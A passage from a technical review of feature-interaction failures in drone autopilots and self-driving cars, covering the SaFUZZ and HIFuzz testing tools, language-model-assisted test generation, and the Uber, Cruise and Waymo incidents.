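A repair in flight comes too late for many bad combinations. In the 2024 study, 77% of the failures among the 6,561 configurations happened during take-off. The program also reaches the drone by radio, so it could not help if that link failed. Rejecting known bad combinations before take-off would avoid both problems, but it would miss any that nobody had found yet.

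Such a check would also have to apply to changes during flight. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* points out that an attacker could sabotage a PX4 drone with a series of commands that each set a valid value.

### Is a setting a feature?

Purandare and Cohen call each setting a feature, in Kästner's sense of a configuration option. But a gain is not a unit of functionality, because it has no purpose apart from the controller and nobody can remove it. Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) use the word even more broadly in *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, treating pilots and weather as features.

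A gain also has no requirement of its own, so the failing combinations are not feature-interaction failures under the strict definition. They have the same logical form if the mission counts as a shared requirement, because the drone completes it with either change alone but not with both. An integration component can't resolve these failures by deciding between two gains, because gains don't issue competing commands. Engineers instead have to restrict the combinations or redesign the controller.

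Other settings control real features, such as whether a failsafe is on or how long it waits. Combinatorial testing suits these well, but only if the test flights trigger the failsafes. In the 2024 study, the settings stayed fixed during each flight, and no flight included a lost link or pilot takeover.

Such flights would miss the problem behind the crash under the bridge, because the two timers involved would pass every test in which the link held and most tests in which the link failed somewhere else. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes another problem that depends on timing. PX4 allows the home position to change during a flight, and missions with relative altitudes measure height from it. If home changes while the drone is flying to a waypoint, PX4 may reinterpret the waypoint's height and never register that the drone has reached it.

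A covering array can include the time of an event as one more setting, and Chambers and colleagues vary delays in their tests. But if the tests try only a few times, they may all miss a dangerous ten-second interval, and repeating the 13 tests for every second of a ten-minute flight would require 7,800 tests.

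## Injecting timed events into drone missions

SaFUZZ, a fuzz-testing tool from Chambers and colleagues, waits until a simulated drone reaches a chosen state, such as hovering, and sends it a command a chosen time later. Fuzz testing means running a system on many automatically varied inputs or events to provoke failures. Tying each event to what the drone is doing avoids having to test it at every second of a flight, since most seconds are much alike.

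The group tried SaFUZZ on Drone Response, its own software for search-and-rescue missions with several drones. The autopilot in this study was PX4.

### From a hazard to a test flight

A team member with eight years of drone experience began by drawing a hazard tree, a diagram that divides general dangers into more specific ones. It had four main branches: faulty changes of state, failsafes that don't work, human mistakes such as leaving the throttle in the wrong position, and feature interactions. The team did not intend the tree to be complete.

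Three of the researchers then wrote test specifications. Each one lists the options SaFUZZ can use to build a test, such as the drone's state, the autopilot's mode, the command to send, the delay before sending it, and the wind. It also excludes impossible combinations, such as taking off in LAND mode. A person must also supply a mission that puts the drone in the right situation. For example, a test of what happens at a geofence, the boundary of a permitted area, needs a route that reaches the geofence.

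A single test then runs as follows:

1. SaFUZZ sets up the simulator, including any wind, sensor noise or geofence.
2. It starts the mission and waits for the first moment when the drone is in the chosen state and mode.
3. It waits for a further delay, picked at random from a short, medium or long range.
4. It sends the command in a form that imitates the pilot's handheld controller.
5. It records the rest of the flight and resets everything.

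SaFUZZ acts only on the first occurrence of a state, so it could miss a fault that appears only the second time a drone hovers.

### Deciding whether the drone did the right thing

A test oracle is the procedure that decides whether a test passed, failed or was invalid. Purandare and Cohen passed any flight that reached all its waypoints in time. That rule would give the wrong result here, because a drone should stop and hover when a pilot takes control mid-mission. If it completes the mission instead, it should fail the test.

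SaFUZZ's oracle is a decision tree that uses the flight record to assign each test one of the three verdicts. A test is invalid if the drone never reached the chosen state or had left it before the delay ended. Without this verdict, a late command could count as evidence about a state the drone was no longer in.

Building the tree took about six hours, and correcting it took another hour or two. One correction involved the hover command. On multirotor drones, PX4 carries out this command by entering position mode, because the drone behaves much the same way in both modes. The tree checked for a separate hover mode and wrongly reported a failure when it didn't find one.

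### From failed flights to a cause

Many failed tests are near-copies of each other, so SaFUZZ sorts them into groups before anyone looks at them. It describes each test by a list of numbers, with choices such as the mode coded as 0 or 1, and applies K-means clustering, which looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's average. The spread of a group is

W = Σ ‖x − μ‖²

where x is a test in the group and μ is the average. More groups always allow less spread, so SaFUZZ stops adding them when another would make little difference. It picks the most typical and the least typical test from each group and flies many variations of them. This saves work, but an unusual failure that happens to lie between those two extremes gets no further attention.

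One failure SaFUZZ examined this way happened during takeoff. Drone Response starts a takeoff in PX4's STABILIZED mode, then switches to OFFBOARD mode, in which the mission program steers. SaFUZZ requested position mode, which should give the pilot control, in 20 flights for each range of delays.

| Delay after takeoff began | Flights that ignored the request |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
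| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

When the researchers sorted the flights by the autopilot's mode at the moment of the request, they found that the request failed every time in STABILIZED and never in OFFBOARD. The team had not known about this behaviour. Later requests succeeded more often because the drone was more likely to have switched to OFFBOARD by then. From this table alone, an engineer might attribute the difference to the delay itself and tell pilots to wait five seconds before taking over.

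If SaFUZZ spread the delays evenly and the switch always came at the same time, the 65% figure implies that the switch came at about 1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds. With only 20 flights, anything from about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds would be plausible. A drone that took longer to leave STABILIZED could still fail to respond to its pilot after five seconds, so advice based on the mode would be more reliable than advice based on the delay.

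SaFUZZ records such results in a truth table, with one row for each combination of conditions, and derives a fault tree from it. A fault tree shows a failure at the top and the conditions that lead to it underneath. A cut set is a group of conditions that together are enough to cause the failure, and it is minimal if removing any one of them means the rest are no longer enough. For the takeoff failure, it is

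takeoff ∧ request for position mode ∧ autopilot in STABILIZED

Takeoff and a request are not enough to cause a failure, because the drone obeyed every late request. Replacing the third condition with "short delay" would also give a sufficient set, but it would miss the 13 failures at medium delays. "Medium delay" would not be sufficient, because seven flights with medium delays passed.

The tree can include only conditions that the researchers recorded. If they had not logged the mode, delay would have been the best available explanation. Keeping the drone in STABILIZED for ten seconds and repeating the late requests would be an even stronger test, because it would separate the effect of the mode from that of the delay.

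### What 11,160 tests found

The researchers ran three specifications, which took 248 hours on one eight-core computer, or about 80 seconds per test.

| What the specification tested | Tests | Failing runs | Failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot inputs during autonomous flight | 3,600 | 10 | F2, F8, F9 |
| Failsafe commands, with wind and sensor disturbances | 6,480 | 56 | F1, F5, F6, F10, F11 |
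| Pilot inputs around a geofence breach | 1,080 | 11 | F3, F4, F7 |

Drone Response's lead architect reviewed the eleven failure types with a researcher in two meetings. Seven (F1 to F7) concerned the handling of modes or states, and F8 was in PX4 itself. The other three were false alarms caused by the decision tree.

| Failure | What happened in simulation | Result in real flight |
|---|---|---|
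| F1 | A hovering drone ignored a command to land | Recurred |
| F2 | The drone ignored a pilot taking control during takeoff | Recurred |
| F3 | Switching to OFFBOARD during a landing made the drone alternate between modes | Recurred |
| F4 | While returning after a geofence breach, the drone ignored the pilot until it had landed | Did not recur |
| F5 | The drone ignored a command to return during takeoff | Recurred |
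| F6 | GPS noise made the drone alternate between landing and taking off | Not flown |
| F7 | After a geofence warning, the drone ignored a pilot taking control | Did not recur |
| F8 | The motors stayed armed after a landing in STABILIZED | Not flown |

The failure counts are hard to reconcile with the takeoff results. The first specification has five states, four pilot inputs, three ranges of delay and two throttle positions, which makes 120 combinations. If SaFUZZ had divided its 3,600 tests evenly, each combination would have had 30 tests, and about 180 tests would have requested position mode during takeoff. At the rates in the takeoff table, about 99 of those should have failed, but only ten of all 3,600 runs did. The oracle may have marked many tests invalid, or SaFUZZ may have chosen some combinations more often than others.

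The totals are therefore poor estimates of how often these failures occur, and they don't show whether interactions are more common in emergencies. About 1% of the geofence tests failed, compared with 0.3% of the tests of pilot inputs in ordinary flight, but this difference could come from how the researchers chose the tests.

A comparison with the developers' own record is more informative. The researchers froze a copy of Drone Response from January 2024 and ran SaFUZZ on it in July 2025. Between those dates, the developers made 889 commits (recorded changes) to the main version. A program picked out 147 that mentioned a mode or state, and the researchers found that four of these fixed real errors in switching between modes or states. According to the architect, the developers had found only one of the eight genuine failures, F1, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real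 flights. They had also fixed one other switching error, involving a state that didn't exist in the frozen copy.

This is good evidence that SaFUZZ finds faults that a competent team can overlook for a long time. It doesn't show much about how many faults SaFUZZ misses, because the developers' record contained only one known failure to check it against. The search of the commits could also have missed a fix whose description didn't name a mode or state.

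The study covered a single system, and the group that built it also wrote the hazard tree, the specifications and the oracle. Outsiders might need much longer to write them, or might choose less productive tests. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare SaFUZZ with any other method. Comparing it with even a simple program that changed modes at random moments would have shown how much the careful choice of states contributes.

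### Which failures were feature interactions

Only the geofence specification targeted feature interactions. It accounts for about a tenth of the tests and for failures F3, F4 and F7. Of these, only F3 recurred in flight, so it is the study's strongest evidence about interactions.

F3 involves a geofence response and the mission program:

1. The drone breaches the geofence, and the autopilot starts to land it.
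2. During the landing, someone switches the drone back to OFFBOARD.
3. The drone acts on an old position command from the mission program and flies jerkily while the mode alternates between OFFBOARD and LAND.

In the real flight, the drone nearly crashed, and the test pilot had to take over. Landing after a breach and following the mission program in OFFBOARD are both reasonable behaviours. A plausible fix is to discard old position commands whenever the drone leaves OFFBOARD, so that the mission program has to send a new one before it regains control.

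Even F3 may not meet the strict definition, because the researchers, unlike Ben Abdessalem's group with its car features, did not test each feature alone. Reusing an old command could be a fault in the mission program that would also appear without a geofence.

Failures from the other specifications might qualify, however. In F2, the pilot's takeover works once the drone is in OFFBOARD but not during the first part of a takeoff. If takeover and takeoff each work separately, this too has the form of an interaction. F1 seems to be an ordinary omission, since the developers fixed it by adding a missing response to the LAND command. It resembles an interaction because the real drone began to land and then flew on to its next waypoint, probably with OFFBOARD still active.

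In F5, the drone ignored a command to return to its launch point during takeoff. The team classed this as a missing requirement because nobody had specified what the drone should do. They decided afterwards that it should land, so under the strict definition there was no requirement to violate until then.

F5 was still a real problem. In the field, the team shut down the mission program after the drone ignored the command, but could not disarm the drone until they had flown another takeoff by hand. SaFUZZ could flag the failure because its decision tree specified a response that the written requirements had left out. In the false alarms, the drone's behaviour also differed from what the tree specified, but people judged the tree to be wrong. A test oracle such as this tree therefore acts as a specification, and someone has to check it as carefully as any other.

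### Repeating the failures in the air

The team tried to reproduce six of the failures by flying a real six-rotor drone with the frozen software and the same version of PX4, and four recurred. The team left out F6 because nobody could control the GPS conditions, and F8 because landing in STABILIZED risked a crash.

In these flights, a person rather than SaFUZZ timed the mode changes, watching the drone's state on a screen and telling the pilot when to switch. The spoken cue and the pilot's reaction can easily take a second or more. The takeoff failure still appeared because its window lasted several seconds, but a failure with a window of a tenth of a second would probably have been missed.

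Chambers and colleagues conclude that F4 and F7 did not recur because the simulator represents geofences poorly. This is plausible, but timing might also explain F4. In the field, the geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected, so the pilot's command may have arrived at a different point in the drone's response. Repeated flights would help distinguish the two explanations, because a failure that occurs 65% of the time, as the takeoff failure did at medium delays, would be absent from about one flight in three.

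The team flew only scenarios in which SaFUZZ had already found failures. The flights could therefore reveal false alarms, but not what *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls false confidence, which arises when real failures do not appear in simulation.

The same software had already had at least one such failure. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe a takeoff bug that affected their drones for months. It appeared in about one in seven real takeoffs but never in the simulator. At that rate, a team would need about 20 takeoffs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

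Twenty takeoffs are easy to run in a simulator but much harder to run in the field, where the wind changes between flights. Vierhauser, Meixner and Biffl (2024), in *Scenario-Based Field Testing of Drone Missions*, report that their flight tests typically need four to six people, including pilots, a mission commander and a safety inspector. They describe most field testing as improvised and poorly documented, and propose a written scenario in which each step has a starting condition, an action, an expected result and a responsible person. This would make a failed attempt to reproduce F4 easier to interpret because the team could check what each person had done and when.

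Better physics would close only part of the gap between simulation and real flight. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) argues that performance and information are also lost where separate pieces of software and hardware meet. This matters for mode changes because a simulated request reaches the autopilot as a software message, whereas a real one also passes through a switch, a radio transmitter and a receiver.

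### Putting a person at the controls

HIFuzz, the group's earlier tool, used the same drone software but focused on human actions. It followed a 2023 incident in which one of the group's drones crossed a geofence, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Nobody had configured a response to a geofence breach, and the pilot had left the throttle slightly above neutral.

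HIFuzz runs tests at three levels. First, a program acts as the pilot in a simulator, so HIFuzz can run many tests. People then repeat selected tests in the simulator with a real handheld controller, acting when a phone app prompts them. Finally, after a safety review, people repeat some tests with real drones.

The team ran 700 of about 160,000 possible combinations with the simulated pilot, selected 29 for people to repeat, and had flown one outdoors by the time of publication. Four researchers judged the 29 results. They agreed at once on 17, and after discussion classed 19 of the 29 as problematic. An automated verdict can hide this kind of disagreement. In three of the tests, for example, the pilot pressed the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed at once. Another flew back to its launch point, which avoided a crash but was not what the pilot had asked for. In the third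 test, the pilot and the onboard software kept overriding each other until the drone crashed.

The most useful finding was a conflict between two rules for the throttle. PX4 would arm the motors only with the throttle fully down, but a pilot who later took control needed it in neutral, or the drone would drop at once. Each rule is sensible on its own. The team's procedure left the pilot to resolve the conflict by moving the throttle during takeoff.

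The simulated pilot could show the effect of putting the throttle stick in the wrong position, but not why pilots kept doing it. Real pilots usually remembered to move the stick, but often put it slightly wrong because they were supervising several drones. A reminder would not have solved this, so the team rewrote the takeoff routine to allow arming with the throttle in neutral. The repair worked in the one outdoor test.

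Two other HIFuzz findings are relevant to the later SaFUZZ study. The most common problem, seen in seven tests, was that the onboard software ignored a human command, which resembles F2. Most of the planned repairs were still in the development queue when HIFuzz was published. The claim that the developers had missed almost all of SaFUZZ's failures may therefore partly reflect slow repairs, at least for this type of failure. Chambers and colleagues also warned that pilots could switch to OFFBOARD from the handheld controller, and that the drone would then stop responding to the controller. F3 begins with such a switch. Removing that option would prevent one way F3 can start, although the mission program might still reactivate OFFBOARD itself.

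### Letting language models write the tests

SaFUZZ's specifications and oracle are handwritten, which limits how many hazards a small team can cover. Many automatic drone test generators vary the drone's surroundings rather than the timing of commands. In the UAV Testing Competition, held since 2024 and described in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), programs place box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre area and score well if the drone passes close to the obstacles and the tests differ from each other. This score would not detect a drone that ignored its pilot but stayed well away from every obstacle.

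One use of language models in drone testing is to guide existing tools. *SAFLITE* (2024) used one to estimate which test inputs were most likely to violate a safety property that the tester had described. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models for more of the testing process in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. One model writes a scenario based on reports of past drone incidents, others turn it into a mission and simulator settings, and another analyses the flight record.

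Two experienced testers rated all 25 generated scenarios relevant and useful, but drone developers said that current simulators could not run such detailed scenarios directly. One scenario called for a person drowning in a river, whose movements the simulator could not reproduce. The analysis model identified the fault in all seven flight records it was given. Each record contained a deliberately introduced sensor fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would report a fault when there was none. It also didn't test feature interactions, which can occur when every sensor is working.

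*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a later design in which a language model would study a failed flight and suggest variations to test, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of GPS quality. SaFUZZ already flies variations around a failure, but only within options that a person has listed. The proposal is at an early stage and has no test results. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a model may give an overconfident diagnosis or invent a tidy explanation for a failure with several causes. This is a particular danger with feature interactions, because engineers need to avoid blaming a single component.

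The most substantial results come from *Mission (Im)Possible*, whose tool searches the code of PX4 and ArduPilot for logic flaws. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary program traces each command through the code and stores the parts it affects.
2. A language model reads those parts and proposes a possible flaw.
3. A second model writes a test for that flaw and runs it in a simulator.
4. A third compares the flight record with the predicted misbehaviour.

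The tool found 105 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers confirmed by hand. One was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Two PX4 modules access the same vehicle-status variable without coordinating, so the drone occasionally fails to pause its mission when told to. A natural way to look for such a flaw is to repeat the pause command with many different delays, as SaFUZZ would.

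Selecting the relevant code first made a large difference in a small trial, in which four language models looked for the flaw that involves changing the home altitude during a flight. GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when it received only the relevant code, but none of the models found it when they received the complete source files. The tool can also search for interactions directly by looking up two commands together and checking whether they affect the same variable or state. However, the 105 flaws include many kinds of error, not only interaction failures.

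SaFUZZ uses one hand-built tree as the oracle for all its tests, while *Mission (Im)Possible* creates a separate expectation for each suspected flaw. The separate expectations make it possible to test behaviour for which nobody has written a rule. But if a model misidentifies the correct behaviour, the error can affect both the test and the verdict, so the researchers' manual confirmation is important.

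### Can a failsafe be tested at all?

Even a well-chosen test is of little use if the tester can't create the fault reliably or determine what caused the response. Xue, Wang and Wang (2026), in *JTA*, rated three ArduPilot failsafes as high, medium or low on three questions: whether a tester can produce the situation on demand, whether the records show what happened, and whether they show the cause. They rated the autopilot and the test equipment separately and used the lower rating, because good equipment can't make up for information that the autopilot never records.

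| Failsafe | Produce it | Observe it | Identify the cause | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Loss of contact with the ground station | High | Medium | Low | No |
| Unreliable estimate of position or motion | Low | Medium | Low | No |

Xue and colleagues counted a failsafe's tests as adequate only if the tests rated at least medium on every question. They gave the third failsafe a weight of 1.5 because it carries more risk, and the others a weight of 1, so the weighted share of failsafes with adequate tests was 1/(1 + 1 + 1.5) = 28.6%. The precise figure means little because it depends on their own ratings and weights, which they ran no tests to check.

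The reasons for the low ratings are more useful. ArduPilot logs that it has lost contact with the ground station, but the log lacks the detail needed to tell a real loss from an error in the equipment that simulates one. When an unreliable position estimate triggers a landing, the logged reason doesn't clearly distinguish between a large estimation error, a failed health check and poor GPS reception. The SaFUZZ team had related difficulties when it could not reproduce F6's GPS conditions outdoors and had to work out whether F4 and F7 came from the drone or the simulator.

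Logs of a feature interaction often don't record which feature issued the command. Xue and colleagues recommend recording the estimation error, health checks, GPS quality and reason for the mode change together. A tester could then see what triggered a landing instead of inferring it from the order of events in separate logs.

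## What accidents and service failures show

Few accidents have a public record detailed enough to show which behaviours interacted and whether each was correct on its own. Of the four events below, the stoppage of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco comes closest to a feature-interaction failure. The fatal Uber crash in Arizona and Cruise's pedestrian accident don't qualify because a component failed at its own task in each. They are still relevant because Uber's test car had a safety feature switched off to avoid an interaction, and Cruise's car carried out a reasonable manoeuvre after a wrong diagnosis.

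### Tempe, 2018: a protection switched off to avoid a conflict

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The following times, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took from the car's data, appear in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

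| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 | It became "bicycle", with a predicted path outside the car's lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | It became "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
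| 1.2 | 43 | It became "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path, and steering around her was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 41 | The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Both defects were in Uber's software and could cause harm without involving another feature, so the crash was not a feature-interaction failure in the strict sense.

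Between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the software held back emergency braking. Uber had added this one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

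The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but slowly. When the delay ended, about 3.5 metres remained, and full braking would have lowered the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

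Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how fast braking could build up (5 m/s³). At that rate, reaching the 7 m/s² limit takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. These are ordinary feature interactions, one through a shared sensor channel and one through a shared actuator, and they were resolved by disabling one of the features.

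Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, so the real system might have done worse. But the simulated system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so the two systems differed mainly in how they responded.

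Uber later resolved the conflict without switching anything off. By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's emergency braking command takes priority. It had also removed the one-second delay.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, which had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. It did not name the missing feature as the probable cause, but it found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. An engineer who removes a feature to prevent an interaction therefore also needs to establish which accidents the feature was preventing.

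### San Francisco, 2023: a sensible manoeuvre after a wrong diagnosis

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

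| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commanded braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
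| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, which slowed the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

In this case, the behaviour that diagnoses a collision interacted with the one that moves the car afterwards. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software chose its response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After some collisions the car stayed where it was, and after others it pulled over out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

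The software misjudged where the taxi had hit the pedestrian, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California's transport regulator. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate the collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the taxi's side instead of in front of it. If it had identified the collision as frontal, the taxi would have made an emergency stop.

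A second error was also involved. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore went looking for a place to stop when it already had one. In the notation used earlier for fault trees, the movement required

side impact registered ∧ current lane rejected as a stopping place

Exponent identified the wrong diagnosis as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. The taxi would presumably have stayed still if either error had not occurred.

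Under the strict definition, this was a component failure rather than an interaction. The collision detector failed to locate the impact, and it would have failed even without a pull-over feature. Exponent found no evidence of a software fault, but that means only that the program ran as written. Koopman describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, in which a design works as intended but cannot cope with the situation.

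The pull-over feature was arguably at fault too, because it should never move a car with a person underneath. It met its specification only on the assumption that the diagnosis was right. Koopman therefore recommends that before any movement, the software should determine the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including under the car, and wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi had started moving again after less than two.

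Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the collision detector. It reported that the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. The update fixes the known error, but a manoeuvre that relies on one diagnosis could still fail in another unusual collision. Koopman's precautions would help even when the diagnosis is wrong.

The accident also included a helpful interaction. The degraded mode was designed for a car that could no longer move accurately, not to protect trapped people, but it cut the manoeuvre short and stopped the taxi after about 20 feet. The taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

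### San Francisco, 2025: one cautious rule in hundreds of cars

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its taxis to move promptly because critics had complained about earlier robotaxis stopping in traffic. Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis failed in the opposite way, by waiting for people to answer them.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave the regulator this sequence:

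- **From noon:** Traffic lights went dark, and the cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble.
- **About 3 p.m.:** Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- **About 5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

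Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, employees or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. The SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

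Most crossings went well, and Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. The trouble came when what it called a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

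A simple model shows how the same rule can be harmless in a small fleet and block streets in a large one. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The model combines that figure with three assumptions: all 70 are on duty, each answer takes one minute, and a car drives for five minutes before it needs another answer.

A car that never has to queue then completes a cycle every six minutes. The staff can answer 70 requests a minute, so they can serve 70 × 6 = 420 cars without delay. With N cars, where N is more than 420, the average wait in minutes before an employee takes up the request is

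W = N/70 − 6

With 800 cars, W is about 5.4 minutes and about 380 cars are waiting at any moment, even though each car behaves as it did before. Delays would be worse on real streets, because each waiting car also holds up traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

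This has the form of a feature-interaction failure if each car's confirmation rule counts as a feature and prompt crossing is part of the requirement. Hundreds of cars together fail a requirement that one car alone meets, because they compete for the same employees. The two copies of Call ASAP also obstructed each other although each followed a sensible rule. Classen and colleagues' definition would fit somewhat awkwardly, since it requires the problem to disappear when any one feature is removed, and in the model only a group of exactly 421 cars meets that condition.

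Philip Koopman gave a different diagnosis to Fortune (2025), calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, Waymo put more cars on the road than its staff could support. The two descriptions are compatible, because competition for a shared resource disappears if there is enough of it, but they suggest different repairs. Waymo can hire more staff or reduce how often its cars request help. In the model, if cars drove for 15 minutes between requests instead of five, the same 70 people could serve 70 × 16 = 1,120 cars.

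Waymo's repairs were mostly of the second kind. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so it can respond sooner. Because fewer requests mean less human checking, reducing them is safe only if the cars judge dark junctions well on their own.

The classification relies largely on Waymo's own explanation. The company says that some of the 1,593 stops resulted from congestion, other drivers' behaviour or ordinary traffic rather than dark traffic lights, but it has not published a breakdown.

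### A survey drone that changed mode

Chambers and colleagues open their SaFUZZ paper with the crash of a British survey drone, which they date to 2020. Unreliable GPS and compass signals made the drone switch from position control to a mode that keeps it level but doesn't hold its position. The operator did not notice the switch at first and lost control of the drone.

The mode change was reasonable by itself, because a drone can't hold its position without knowing where it is. A pilot who knows about the change can often fly in the simpler mode. The failure involved both an automatic behaviour and a person who thought the drone was still in its earlier mode, so it fits Leveson's broader category of component interaction accidents better than the strict definition. Chambers and colleagues' short account, which cites a press article, gives no times, so it doesn't show whether an alert pilot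 would have had time to recover.

Their other example is a drone that had connection problems after a mode switch and then hit a firefighting aircraft. They date the collision to 2022, but the article they cite is about the Palisades fire, which burned in Los Angeles in January 2025. Their description doesn't identify two features that interfered with each other, so it is not evidence of a feature-interaction failure.

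### Why incident records cannot give a rate

A rate needs a count of feature-interaction failures and a measure of how often they could have happened. Existing records provide neither.

Feature-interaction failures are difficult to count because the records describe components and outcomes rather than interactions. On the recall form, Cruise named the collision detector as the component and entered "NR", for "not reported", as the cause. The form's description of the accident includes the pull-over manoeuvre but not the map error that contributed to it. According to Koopman, Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to the federal road-safety regulator omitted the dragging, which appeared only in the 30-day report, so a researcher who relied on the first two would have recorded an ordinary collision with a pedestrian.

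A feature interaction could go unnoticed among routine rear-end crashes. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of those drivers may have been careless, while others may have hit a car that braked unexpectedly because two of its functions conflicted. Both would be classed as rear-end crashes, and telling them apart would require the software's internal data.

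Even good data may not establish the cause of a failure without a comparison. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues reran each simulated failure with only the responsible feature active, but nobody can rerun a real crash. The closest substitute is a reconstruction like Volvo's, which is only as reliable as its assumptions and often comes from a company with an interest in the result.

Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. The Waymo stoppage could be one failure, up to 829 affected cars, or up to 1,593 failed crossings. The SFCTA's summary refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is for stops. California counts a stop only if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help, so a car that blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds is not counted. Waymo says that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the help was necessary.

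Waymo has not made all of the information public. At a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative said only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later, but it still claims confidentiality for the same data in its quarterly reports. At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote employee supported. Without the number of cars per employee, outsiders cannot calculate where Waymo's real fleet would pass the threshold in the model.

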